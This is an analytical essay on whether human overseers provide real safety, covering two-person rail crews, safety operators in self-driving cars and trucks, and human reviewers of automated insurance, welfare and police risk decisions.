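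An accident at Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, in July 2013 started the federal debate. A crude oil train with a one-person crew rolled away after the engineer had left it parked, and derailed in the town. The explosions and fires killed 47 people and forced 2,000 to leave their homes. The FRA ordered a review of crew size the next month.

Lac-Mégantic is weaker evidence for a two-person rule than it first appears. Nobody was on board when the train began to roll, so a second crew member could have made a difference only before that, by helping to secure the train or by asking whether the engineer had done enough. The FRA argues that a second person does help secure trains, because a lone engineer can't set the hand brakes without breaking federal rules. Those rules forbid relying on air brakes to hold an unattended train, and they require a check that the hand brakes will hold it with the air brakes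 released.

That makes prevention plausible, but it doesn't show that a second person would have prevented this accident. In 2019, six years after Lac-Mégantic, the FRA wrote that it had no information suggesting that a second crew member could have prevented any previous accident involving a one-person crew. In the 2024 rule, the agency also considers the possibility of a train running away because a second crew member failed to set enough hand brakes. It says this would not negate the need for a second person, because the cause could be bad training or a rule violation. That is a fair point, but if a runaway with one person aboard is evidence for the rule, a runaway with two people aboard must be at least some evidence against it.

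The better evidence comes from near misses. A former engineer testified that he sounded the horn and bell at a young child on the track, but the child didn't move. His conductor ran out onto the nose of the locomotive, where the child could see him, and the engineer credited the conductor with saving the child's life. SMART-TD published another account, in which conductor Mike Bobrosky saw a nine-year-old boy standing on the track inside a tunnel as his train rounded a bend in Pennsylvania. The crew made an emergency stop and missed the boy by inches. Bobrosky said he had seen him "way before the engineer" and didn't know whether a train with a one-person crew would have stopped.

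Both are cases of real oversight that automatic braking isn't designed to handle, but supporters of the rule selected them. Nobody has counted how often a conductor sees a danger first, how often the engineer would have seen it in time anyway, or how often both miss it. The FRA received about 13,500 comments on its proposal, and more than 98.5% were in favor, but that support doesn't fill the gap in the accident data.

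### Helping after an accident

A second person is more obviously useful once something has gone wrong, because a lone engineer can't stay at the controls and also walk back along the train. Not long after Lac-Mégantic, an oil train hit a derailed grain train at Casselton, North Dakota. The oil train had more than one crew member, and the crew took what the FRA called "heroic actions" to keep the fire from getting out of control. Supporters of the rule often mention the two accidents together, but Casselton is evidence about the response to a crash, since the larger crew hadn't prevented the collision.

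Smaller emergencies are probably much more common. A stopped train can block a road crossing, and SMART-TD said in a 2018 letter that uncoupling it to let vehicles through takes two people. One commenter told the FRA about an ambulance that would have waited far longer without a second crew member. A firefighters' union worried that a lone engineer would be less likely to tell rescuers what the train was carrying.

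SMART-TD also describes an Oklahoma crew that saw a woman waving for help beside the track. The conductor, Cristhian Sosa, walked back 26 cars and found her cold, bleeding and barely able to get up after two days adrift on a lake on an air mattress. The crew warmed her in a locomotive and took her to meet an ambulance. The rescue certainly helped her, but it isn't evidence about train accidents because the train hadn't harmed her.

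Somebody has to do this work, but that person may not have to ride on the train. Opponents of the rule suggested ground-based conductors who could drive to wherever they were needed. A conductor on a three-mile train might have to walk for an hour to reach the last car. A colleague in a truck could get there sooner if they were nearby, but could take much longer in remote country. The FRA itself lets smaller railroads run trains with one person if they have a plan that sets out who will respond and how quickly. Regulators could test these arrangements by measuring how long crossings stay blocked under each, without waiting years for enough crashes to compare.

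The best-supported reason for a second person on a long freight train may be that they can help after an accident, such as a derailment. This isn't oversight in the strict sense, because the helper doesn't catch the error, but it could make a conductor well worth having even if they never correct the engineer.

### Looking after passengers

The FRA allows one-person crews on many passenger trains. Besides the established services in the table, it exempts trains of one or two self-propelled cars if the engineer can walk directly into the passenger area and the railroad has any required emergency plan. It also exempts urban transit lines that share track with the national network at separate times and have an approved safety plan. These conditions mostly concern how passengers would get help, and hardly any concern having a second person watch the signals.

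Passenger crews, unlike freight crews, also have to close the doors safely. On most New York subway trains a conductor does this while another worker drives. On many British trains the driver does both jobs and checks the doors with mirrors or camera screens. Someone watching the platform could stop a train from leaving with a passenger caught in a door. The American freight evidence on whether conductors catch missed signals can't show whether a conductor does this better than a driver with a good camera.

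Passenger conductors may also check tickets, give directions and make people feel safer, much as elevator attendants did. Passengers might reasonably choose to pay for these services. But a survey showing that passengers like having a conductor would not be evidence that conductors reduce accidents. Passengers could also lose something when a conductor is removed, even if drivers can manage the doors safely.

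### Jobs, wages and the cost of the rule

The unions openly want to keep conductors' jobs, though the conductors also do real work. When Governor Glenn Youngkin of Virginia vetoed a bill requiring two-person crews in 2024, SMART-TD accused him of opposing both public safety and "protecting Virginia railroad workers' jobs and pensions". Its president, Jeremy Ferguson, had earlier told members that the railroads wanted fewer workers, more money and a cheaper, less safe workplace.

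BLET, the engineers' union, wants Congress to go further and require a certified engineer and a certified conductor on each train. Its president, Mark Wallace, distinguishes between "protecting a number" and protecting the qualified people who do the work. He has a point, because a headcount is a poor measure of skill, the second of the four conditions. The proposal would also secure one job on each train for each union. In an earlier round of contract talks, the two unions' presidents told members that each union must protect its own half of the crew.

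Vantuono's *FRA Issues Crew Size NPRM* reports that the AAR said the 2022 proposal had "a complete absence of safety justification". The AAR told the FRA that nothing showed one-person crews to be less safe, and that railroads could manage the risks of hazardous cargo with precautions designed for those risks. It got part of what it wanted on hazardous cargo, because the proposal would have banned one-person crews on trains with the most dangerous cargoes and the final rule permits some of them.

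Railroads also make a safety argument. AAR-sponsored research estimated that automation could cut trucking companies' costs by around 29%. If railroads must keep paying two people while trucks get cheaper, freight will move to the roads, where opponents of the rule say accidents are more common. The rule could then make transport as a whole more dangerous, even if it made trains slightly safer. This is possible, but depends on how much the rule adds to costs. The FRA replied that it expected no such shift, and that no US railroad had yet shown it had technology reliable enough to replace the second person.

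The FRA's cost estimate is hard to defend. The agency put the cost of the rule at $6.6 million over ten years, mostly for paperwork and equipment, and left out the second person's wages on the grounds that the large railroads already pay them. Yet *Railroads Ask 11th Circ. To Void New Train Crew Size Rule* (Chiem, 2024) reports that the railroads said in their court filing that labor costs would surge. George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center commented that US railroads already use at least two people, so the FRA was regulating against cuts they might make in future.

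The rule's cost and benefit both depend on what railroads would do without it. If they would keep two-person crews anyway, the rule costs the large railroads almost nothing and prevents almost no accidents on their trains. If they would cut to one person, the rule may prevent some accidents, but it costs them a second wage on every affected train. The FRA assumed railroads would cut crews when it estimated the benefit, but assumed they wouldn't when it estimated the cost. It defended this by saying that railroads could avoid the extra wages by winning approval for one-person crews. But in court, its lawyer said the agency expected two-person crews to remain the general rule.

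### The court challenge

Six railroads and two trade groups sued, and on August 11, 2026, the Eleventh Circuit upheld the rule by two votes to one. The statute lets the government issue railroad safety rules "as necessary", which the railroads read as "only if essential". Judge Robin Rosenbaum held that the phrase leaves the agency to decide when to act, so the court only had to decide whether the FRA had considered the issues and explained itself reasonably. She accepted the near-miss accounts as evidence and said the agency didn't need statistics, quoting an earlier ruling that an agency "need not suffer the flood before building the levee". She added that the railroads had produced no evidence that crew size made no difference.

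Judge Elizabeth Branch, dissenting, would have struck down the rule because of the missing wages and because the FRA had relied in 2024 on largely the same research it had found inadequate in 2019, without properly explaining why it now drew the opposite conclusion. She noted that the agency's source on longer trains used data from 2008 to 2017, so the trend predated 2019, and that the agency had never identified an accident caused by having one person instead of two. The majority thought the FRA had explained enough and did not need to give a special explanation for departing from a decision that another court had thrown out.

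Branch has the stronger argument about the evidence, and Rosenbaum answers that the law doesn't require more evidence. Like the Supreme Court's 1968 decision on the Arkansas full-crew laws, the ruling settles who gets to choose the crew size but doesn't establish that two people are safer.

The court upheld the entire rule. FreightWaves' *Federal court upholds challenge to FRA’s two-person rail crew rule*, whose headline gets the result backwards, reports that the trade groups were considering their options. In *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Full Crew Railroad Regulation 2-1*, the National Taxpayers Union, which opposes the rule, expected a request for the full court to hear the case, followed by an appeal to the Supreme Court. BLET credited the Trump administration with the victory. The first Trump administration had withdrawn the proposal, the Biden administration had revived it, and the second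 Trump administration defended the resulting rule in court.

### State laws

States acted while the federal government kept changing its position. According to SMART-TD, 12 states had laws or regulations on two-person crews by the end of 2023. Ohio, Minnesota and New York passed theirs that year. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's bill in December after vetoing one the year before, and SMART-TD suggested that the February 2023 derailment at East Palestine, Ohio, might have changed her mind. The New York law sets rising fines for large and regional railroads that run freight trains with fewer than two people.

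The FRA has twice tried to override these state laws, with opposite policies. In 2019, it withdrew its proposed two-person minimum and claimed that the withdrawal overrode the state laws. A federal appeals court threw that out in 2021. The judges objected that the agency had gone from proposing a minimum of two people to imposing a maximum of one, according to FreightWaves' *US Circuit Court rejects FRA’s actions on train crew size*. The 2024 rule is also meant to override state crew laws, except those addressing "essentially local" hazards, according to the law firm Kaplan Kirsch's *FRA Issues Final Two Crewmember Rule*. If courts uphold that override, the unions could lose some protection in states with stricter laws, because the federal rule lets many smaller railroads run trains with one person.

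A minimum crew size also doesn't determine who fills the positions. In November 2026, workers at the Wheeling & Lake Erie railroad struck for nine hours against crew reductions. *Wheeling & Lake Erie railroad workers carry out nine-hour strike* (World Socialist Web Site, 2026) reports that management triggered the strike by using supervisors to run trains when qualified, rested union members were available. Two qualified supervisors would presumably meet the minimum and might keep just as good a lookout, but the union's members would still lose the work.

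## Human safety operators in self-driving vehicles

Companies that develop self-driving cars and trucks usually begin with an employee on board who can take over, and remove that employee once they think the software is good enough. Unions and some legislators want the law to require a person in the vehicle. The operator's job is closer to pure oversight than a train conductor's, because the software does all the driving unless something goes wrong.

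### Who can take over, and how fast

| Arrangement | What the person sees | What the person can do | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test driver at the wheel | The road | Brake, steer or switch the system off | A second or two, if already watching |
| Monitor in the passenger seat | The road, and often a screen | Warn the driver or, in some cars, order a stop | Slower, because someone or something else has to act |
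| Remote assistant | Camera images and data from the car | Answer the car's questions or suggest a path | Seconds or longer |
| Nobody on board except passengers | Whatever the passengers notice | Ask the car to pull over, or call for help | Too slow to prevent most collisions |

Waymo, which runs the largest driverless taxi service in the United States, describes its remote staff as advisers. The car sends them a question, such as whether a lane is closed, and its software keeps driving and can reject their answer. If an answer takes five seconds, a car moving at 45 miles an hour travels 330 feet before receiving it. That delay is acceptable when the car is stuck behind a double-parked van, but the answer would come too late if a child ran into the road. Remote assistants also depend on the software to detect when it needs help, so they may never see the mistakes it makes with high confidence.

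Even a person on board can have little control over the vehicle. In May 2025 the truck developer Aurora began hauling freight in Texas with nobody in the driver's seat. About two weeks later it put an observer there because the truck's manufacturer, Paccar, had asked for one. Aurora said the truck did not need the observer, who would not drive it. The observer could see the road, but the software was still responsible for every driving task. A rule that only required a person on board would treat this observer the same as an alert test driver.

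### The Tempe crash

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's data and a camera facing the operator, Rafaela Vasquez. The car, a modified Volvo, was travelling at about 44 miles an hour.

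| Seconds before impact | The software | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not detected Herzberg | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects her and labels her a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Labels her a bicycle, not in the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision and holds off braking for one second | Looks up about a second before impact |
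| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages when the operator takes the wheel | Starts to steer |

The software never identified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Each time it changed her label, it discarded her earlier positions and had to predict her path again without them. It also did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times and its operators routinely encountered such pedestrians.

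Uber's engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so they programmed it to wait one second when only hard braking could prevent a collision. After that second, it would brake hard only if it could still avoid the collision completely, not to soften the impact. Volvo's emergency braking would probably have done better. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, the car avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations of her path and hit her at under 10 miles an hour in the other three. But Uber's system switched off Volvo's, partly because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies.

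Vasquez was the main safeguard in an emergency, but the software did not alert her until a fifth of a second before impact. Earlier in the trip, it had warned her that it was disengaging, and she had taken control three seconds later.

Vasquez could still have prevented the crash without an alert. Street lights lit the crossing, nothing blocked her view, and the NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start reacting. For 34% of the time the car was moving, Vasquez was looking down towards the bottom of the center console. Her account was streaming a television show for the whole trip. According to TTNews' *Backup Driver in Autonomous Uber Death Pleads Guilty*, her lawyers said that the show was on a phone on the passenger seat and that she was looking at work messages on another phone.

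### How Uber had set up the job

Uber had trained Vasquez for at least three weeks, and she had completed the route 73 times with the software driving. Uber instructed operators to keep their hands above the wheel and a foot above the brake, watch the road and the software, and record unusual events. When she began training in 2017, one employee sat at the wheel while another recorded events on a laptop. That autumn Uber gave both tasks to one person, who used a simpler tablet, and said the change allowed it to run more cars.

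The NTSB concluded that this removed a second lookout and gave the remaining operator more to do, including looking away from the road to use the tablet. It also left Vasquez alone for long stretches in a car where she rarely had to intervene, conditions in which people's attention is known to lapse.

Uber had a camera pointed at its operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, usually checking only after someone reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 operators breaking the phone ban and dismissed nine of them. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings, and she had received a performance award in late 2017. She had little reason to expect that anyone would notice if she stopped watching the road.

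Other operators did intervene. Uber's cars had 37 earlier crashes and incidents while the software was driving. In one, an oncoming vehicle had entered the test car's lane, and the operator took over, steered away and hit a parked car, which was presumably less harmful than a head-on collision would have been. These 37 cases exclude takeovers that ended without a crash or other incident, so they can't show how often operators prevented one.

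When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it again put two employees in each car. It also left Volvo's emergency braking on, stopped the software from delaying its own braking and limited the cars to 25 miles an hour. Because Uber made these changes together, no one could tell from its later record how much the second person contributed.

### Who took the blame

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also listed contributing factors, including Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. The county attorney's office in Phoenix had worked with Uber before, so it passed the decision on charges to Polk, another county's attorney (Polk, 2019). Polk found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company (Fortune, 2019).

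Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road. Under Uber's procedures, she had several jobs, though she wasn't using the tablet at the time of the crash.

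Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, uses the crash to illustrate a wider pattern in which the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure they had limited power to prevent, protecting the technology's reputation. The name comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. The idea is close to the "liability sponge" in *Humans in the Loop*, but Elish stresses that nobody has to plan it. The designers and managers who shaped the accident made their decisions out of sight months or years earlier, while reporters can find the operator the same day. In Tempe, the police chief said within days that Uber was probably not at fault and that charges against the operator were possible. The NTSB first described the software failures two months later.

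Elish does not think this happens after every accident. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine, gave several patients massive overdoses. The technicians had no way of seeing the fault. The accidents became public only after months of investigation, and newspapers blamed the computer.

Vasquez fits the concept only partly. The operators at Three Mile Island, another of Elish's examples, lacked the readings they needed, whereas Vasquez had a clear view, working brakes and enough time. She deserved some of the blame. But Uber had decided to disable the Volvo's automatic braking, remove the second employee and leave the recordings mostly unwatched, and the criminal courts dealt only with Vasquez. A law that requires an operator without regulating how the company designs the job could put more workers in her position.

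### The record with nobody on board

According to Elish, Google's self-driving project, which became Waymo, gave up on having a person take over in difficult moments because it could not find a reasonable way to manage the handover. Waymo therefore had both a safety reason and a financial reason to remove the driver.

Waymo's cars have driven more than 270 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reports that by Waymo's own analysis, they had 82% fewer injury crashes through June 2026 than comparable human drivers would have had. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) puts the difference at 841 crashes, which implies about 185 injury crashes, compared with about 1,025 expected with human drivers. The rates would be roughly 0.7 and 3.8 per million miles.

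The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, also found a large difference. Over roughly 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The gap varied by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026), and Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) identifies Austin as an exception. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, objects that crash data on autonomous vehicles are much harder to sort through than human-driver data. This may make the exact percentages unreliable,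 but sorting errors would have to be very large to explain a threefold difference.

Self-driving cars with a low crash rate can still make strange mistakes. On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had driven into a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions, but it paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Carscoops, November 2026) reports that the company had no fix yet for one of the two problems. The NTSB is also investigating a January 2026 collision in which a Waymo car struck a student, who reported minor injuries.

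### Would an operator make these cars safer?

The crash comparisons don't show what an operator adds to safety, because they compare driverless cars with cars driven by people. To measure that, researchers would have to compare cars running the same software with and without an operator at the wheel.

In *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), Schwall and colleagues at Waymo analyzed 6.1 million miles of driving around Phoenix, nearly all with an operator on board. The cars had 18 actual collisions or minor contacts. For each time an operator took over, the researchers also simulated what the car would have done otherwise, and the simulations produced another 29 contacts. On those figures, operators prevented 29 of 47 contacts, or about 62%. This is good evidence of real oversight, although it relies on the company's own simulations and none of the 47 contacts would have been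 expected to cause severe injuries. The data also come from 2019 and 2020 software, and operators have fewer errors to catch as software improves.

The freeway incidents in 2026 involved errors that a person on board could plausibly have corrected. An operator who saw cones and patrol cars would usually have had time to stop without split-second reactions. In many injury crashes, however, another driver hits the driverless car, and an operator could do little about it.

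Assuming an average speed of 15 miles an hour and a cost of $30 an hour, putting an operator in every Waymo car for 271 million miles would have taken roughly 18 million hours and cost about $540 million. If operators had prevented half of the 185 injury crashes, that would have been about $6 million per crash prevented. If they had prevented a tenth, it would have been nearly $30 million. The US Department of Transportation values preventing a death at a little over $13 million, and most injury crashes kill nobody. A permanent operator in a robotaxi is therefore hard to justify on safety grounds unless operators catch a large share of the remaining serious errors. A temporary operator is much easier to justify while a company is testing its cars with new software or on unfamiliar roads.

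### Heavy trucks

Waymo's safety record is weak evidence about the safety of driverless trucks. Its cars drove mostly on city streets, while long-distance trucks spend most of their time on freeways, where Waymo has had to suspend its driverless service. A fully loaded truck can weigh 80,000 pounds, so at the same speed it carries 16 times as much energy as a 5,000-pound car. The trucks also use other companies' software, which may not be as safe as Waymo's.

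Driverless trucks have not yet driven enough miles to show whether they are as safe as vehicles with human drivers. About 1.2 people die on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. If driverless trucks had exactly that rate, they would still have about a 5% chance of going 250 million miles without a death. A few million miles without a death would be likely whether the software was good or mediocre. Companies can learn sooner from minor crashes and near misses, provided that these predict serious crashes.

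An operator in a truck would have a harder job than one in a city taxi, because it is hard to stay alert for hours on an empty freeway. The operator might be more useful once the truck has stopped. Federal rules require a driver to set out warning devices within ten minutes of stopping on the road, which a truck with no one aboard can't do. In October 2025 regulators gave Aurora a temporary waiver to use flashing lights on the cab instead. As with the conductor on a long freight train, some of the best reasons to have a person aboard are the tasks that need doing after a failure.

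### Laws to keep a person on board

California's legislature has twice passed a bill to require a human safety operator in autonomous vehicles weighing 10,001 pounds or more. Assemblymember Cecilia Aguiar-Curry wrote both bills, with support from the Teamsters, the main truck drivers' union. The first, AB 316, passed the Assembly by 69 votes to 4 and the Senate by 36 to 2 in 2023. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, saying that the Department of Motor Vehicles already had the power to regulate these trucks. He vetoed the second, AB 2286, a year later.

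Supporters defended AB 316 on grounds of both safety and jobs. The bill would have required the DMV to report to legislators on how the technology affected public safety and employment before the state let trucks run without an operator. When Newsom vetoed it, he separated the two issues, leaving safety to the DMV and asking the state's labor agency to recommend ways to limit job losses. The bill applied only to vehicles of at least 10,001 pounds, so it would not have covered robotaxis or the Uber car in Tempe.

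California did not allow heavy autonomous trucks on public roads until 2026, when the DMV adopted rules allowing companies to apply to test and deploy them without drivers. Lockridge (2026), in *Autonomous Truck Testing Moves Ahead in California as Teamsters Challenge Rules*, names Aurora and Kodiak among the first to receive test permits. The California Teamsters sued the state on August 5. The union's public case emphasizes jobs. Bonk (2026), in *The California Teamsters union is suing the state over self-driving trucks*, reports the union's warning that around 400,000 people could eventually lose their jobs, while Carscoops' *Teamsters Sue California Claiming Driverless Semis Threaten 200,000 Jobs* (2026) gives half that number. Neither figure measures the trucks' safety. The dispute will probably outlast Newsom's term, and DiFeliciantonio (2026), in *Teamsters sue California over self-driving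 truck rules*, expects the next governor will have to balance the union's concerns against the technology industry's.

Other states have taken different routes:

- **Massachusetts:** The Teamsters have backed state bills that would require a trained person in autonomous vehicles. In 2025 Boston city councillors proposed an ordinance that would do the same in the city and order a study of the effects.
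- **New York:** State law has long required a driver to keep a hand on the wheel, so opponents of driverless taxis only have to block a change. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed allowing commercial services outside New York City in January 2026, and withdrew the plan the next month because legislators did not support it.
- **Kentucky:** In 2024 legislators overrode Governor Andy Beshear's veto of a bill that allowed driverless vehicles. It required a person on board those above 62,000 pounds, but only until July 31, 2026.

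Kentucky's end date avoids one weakness of the old full-crew laws, which stayed in force long after the technology had changed. But legislators set the date in advance, so the requirement was due to end whether or not the trucks had proved safe.

Congress could narrow the states' choices. Guthrie (2026) reports in *ATA backs bill to preserve universal vehicle safety regulations* that the American Trucking Associations, which represents trucking companies, supports a federal bill to keep vehicle safety rules consistent across the country. Traditionally, the federal government regulates vehicles and the states regulate drivers. A requirement for an operator in a self-driving vehicle could count as either kind of regulation.

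### Who decides when the operator leaves

The unions have a stronger argument about who makes the decision. A company chooses when to apply to remove its operators, saves their wages if the application succeeds, and holds most of the evidence about whether it is ready to operate without them. Uber removed the second employee from each car so that it could run more cars, and no regulator had to approve the change.

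A crash involving Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, shows why outsiders might not want to rely on a company's account. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. California's DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits and said the company had not at first shown officials video of the dragging. Cruise disputed this. In 2024 Cruise admitted filing a false report with federal investigators and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. A safety operator in the car might well have kept it still, and would have been a witness the company did not fully control.

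The industry and its supporters reply that companies don't decide alone. California requires permits for each stage, and federal regulators have required companies to report crashes since 2021. If driverless cars do have 82% fewer injury crashes, a rule that makes them more expensive and slows their spread will leave more people riding with human drivers, and some of them will be hurt. R Street Institute's *Teamsters built union on innovation but now they’re suing to stop it* (2026) calls the union's course "obstructionist" and argues that the Teamsters used to adapt to new technology.

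The point about delay is strong for city taxis, which have a long record, but weak for trucks, which don't have one yet. Compulsory crash reports also don't fully address the unions' argument, because they leave out the errors that operators catch. California has also required companies with test permits to report how often the software disengaged or an operator took over. That figure is similar to an override rate and, like an override rate, proves little by itself.

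Regulators could ask companies how many operator takeovers prevented a crash, a figure Waymo calculated in 2020, and have someone outside the company check the simulations. They could then let a company remove its operators once that number had fallen far enough on the roads and in the weather where it planned to drive. This rule would protect operators' jobs only while they were still catching serious errors, which is less protection than the Teamsters want.

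## Human reviewers of automated decisions in insurance, welfare and software

A doctor at an insurance company or a clerk in a job centre may have to review thousands of automated decisions because a law or an employer's rule requires a person to approve each one. Unlike an operator watching a single self-driving truck, these reviewers do not have to keep up with a moving vehicle, so in principle they can take as long as each case needs. But software can produce decisions much faster than people can read them, and the employer decides how many reviewers to hire.

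### Cigna's doctors

Many American states require an insurer's doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, found from internal records that doctors at Cigna, one of the country's largest health insurers, denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

The denials came through a system called PXDX, short for procedure-to-diagnosis. Cigna listed the tests and treatments it would accept for each illness, and software flagged claims that did not match. According to former employees, doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said signing 50 denials took ten seconds.

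Doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on each denial can get through 300,000 in 100 hours. At five minutes each, they would have needed 25,000 hours, or more than 70 doctors working full time for the two months. Alan Muney, whose team built the system, told ProPublica that checking every denial by hand would have meant hiring many more doctors.

Requiring a proper review of each claim might also have removed Cigna's financial reason to deny small claims. Former executives said that an ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna had paid many small claims instead. In 2014 it considered adding a nerve test to its automated review list, and estimated that this would reject 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or about $135 per claim. A proper review would have cost more than that, so if regulators had required one, Cigna would probably have kept paying for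 the test.

The reviews by Cigna's doctors failed at least two of the four conditions for real oversight. The doctors couldn't see a fault without opening the file, and they had no time to judge one. They also had little reason to look, because Cigna sent them a monthly scorecard of how many PXDX cases they had cleared.

ProPublica followed the case of Nick van Terheyden, a doctor who appealed when Cigna refused to pay for his $350 vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency, although the test was meant to detect a deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor ruled that it had been justified, and Cigna paid. One case can't show how often the system was wrong, and neither can appeals, since Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal.

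Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said PXDX speeds up payment for routine screenings, and that the review happens after treatment, so nobody is refused care. It also denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them, but would not give details. Muney argued that the list picked out only claims Cigna had a right to deny.

The evidence that Cigna's review was nominal is the time it took, 1.2 seconds per claim, which is too short for anyone to assess a medical claim. A low override rate would not show this, because if Muney is right, even a doctor who read every file would have changed few decisions.

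Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. Crooks and Liars (2023) reports that one plaintiff's doctor had referred her for an ultrasound because of a suspected risk of ovarian cancer. In March 2025 a federal judge let part of the case go ahead.

### Laws that require a doctor to decide

In 2024 California passed SB 1120, a law on automated insurance denials. State Senator Josh Becker wrote it, and the California Medical Association sponsored it. Since it took effect in January 2025, only a doctor or another qualified health professional may deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Insurers may still use software in the review, but it must take account of the patient's own medical history and circumstances.

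The requirement for a doctor would have changed little at Cigna, where a doctor already signed every PXDX denial. The requirement to consider the patient's history is more demanding, because a list that matches tests to diagnoses ignores that history. But the law sets no minimum time for a review, so a regulator would have to examine how the doctors work to know whether an insurer complies.

Older rules had the same difficulty. California already required a "thorough, fair and objective investigation" of claims in 2022, and Maryland's insurance regulator told ProPublica that doctors who merely approved the software's output would struggle to comply with state law. Arizona's legislature tried tighter wording in 2025. Since July 2026, the state has required an insurer's medical director to review each denial individually and use independent medical judgment, which seems to rule out signing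 50 at a time.

The medical association's interest in SB 1120 differs from a rail union's interest in crew sizes. Most of the association's members treat patients, and they are more likely to be paid when insurers approve claims. The jobs the law might protect belong to doctors who work for the insurers.

No known study has measured whether either law reduced wrongful denials. Patients in California can take a denial to an independent medical review, so researchers could get some evidence by comparing how often outside doctors overturned denials before and after January 2025. However, the few patients who appeal may not be typical.

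### Job-centre clerks in Poland

From 2014 to 2019, Poland's job centres used software to sort unemployed people. According to GISWatch, a clerk interviewed each person at a computer, and the system scored each entry from 0 to 8. The total placed the person in one of three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to be placed in the third profile, which reduced their chances of getting help.

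The clerk's check mattered more because the system gave people no right of appeal, as Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska point out in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*. The designers meant the computer only to advise, but Niklas writes in *Profiling the unemployed* that many clerks let it decide. Others treated the profile as one part of a broader assessment, and some adjusted it to suit what the unemployed person wanted.

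A count of overrides could easily misrepresent how much these clerks influenced outcomes. A clerk who wanted a different profile could have chosen interview answers that produced it, and the record would then show full agreement with the computer. But a change made to please the person being interviewed would not necessarily correct an error.

Staff who accepted the profiles did not necessarily trust them. In the government's own evaluation, 44% of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% thought the system should change. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska note in *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?* that restricted access to such algorithms often makes it impossible to tell whether their designers applied the statistics correctly. Without knowing which profiles were wrong, nobody could work out how many errors the clerks had caught.

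The Polish government scrapped the system because of a legal challenge. The country's Human Rights Commissioner had taken it to the Constitutional Court, mainly on the formal ground that parliament should have specified in law which data the tool could use. The clerks' usefulness as a safeguard was not the main issue.

### Police risk scores in Spain

When a woman in most of Spain reports violence by a current or former partner, a police officer fills in a form in a system called VioGén. Until 2025 the form had 35 indicators, such as death threats or extreme jealousy. The system calculates the risk of another attack, and the result determines how closely the police protect her.

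Eticas' *Auditoría Externa de VioGén* (2022), an outside audit, reports that officers kept the automatic risk level in 95% of cases. Eticas concluded that officers treat the score as more than a recommendation. But the figure comes from a 2014 study and predates several versions of the system. Eticas also restates it as 95% of officers never changing the suggested score, which doesn't follow, because officers would also keep 95% of scores if each of them changed one in 20.

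The rules also lower the override rate, because officers can raise the risk level but can't reduce it. Even an officer with perfect judgment would have to leave every overestimate in place. This restriction has a reasonable purpose, since missing a real danger can lead to a death, whereas unnecessary protection mostly takes up police time.

Martínez Garay, García Ortiz and colleagues show why the same score could not justify harsher measures. A separate VioGén scale flags cases with a risk of very serious or lethal violence, and about 11,000 cases were flagged at any one time in 2024. In a typical year, about 16 women who have previously gone to the police are killed, and the scale would flag at most 13 of their cases. Detaining every flagged man would therefore mean locking up about 846 men for each killing prevented.

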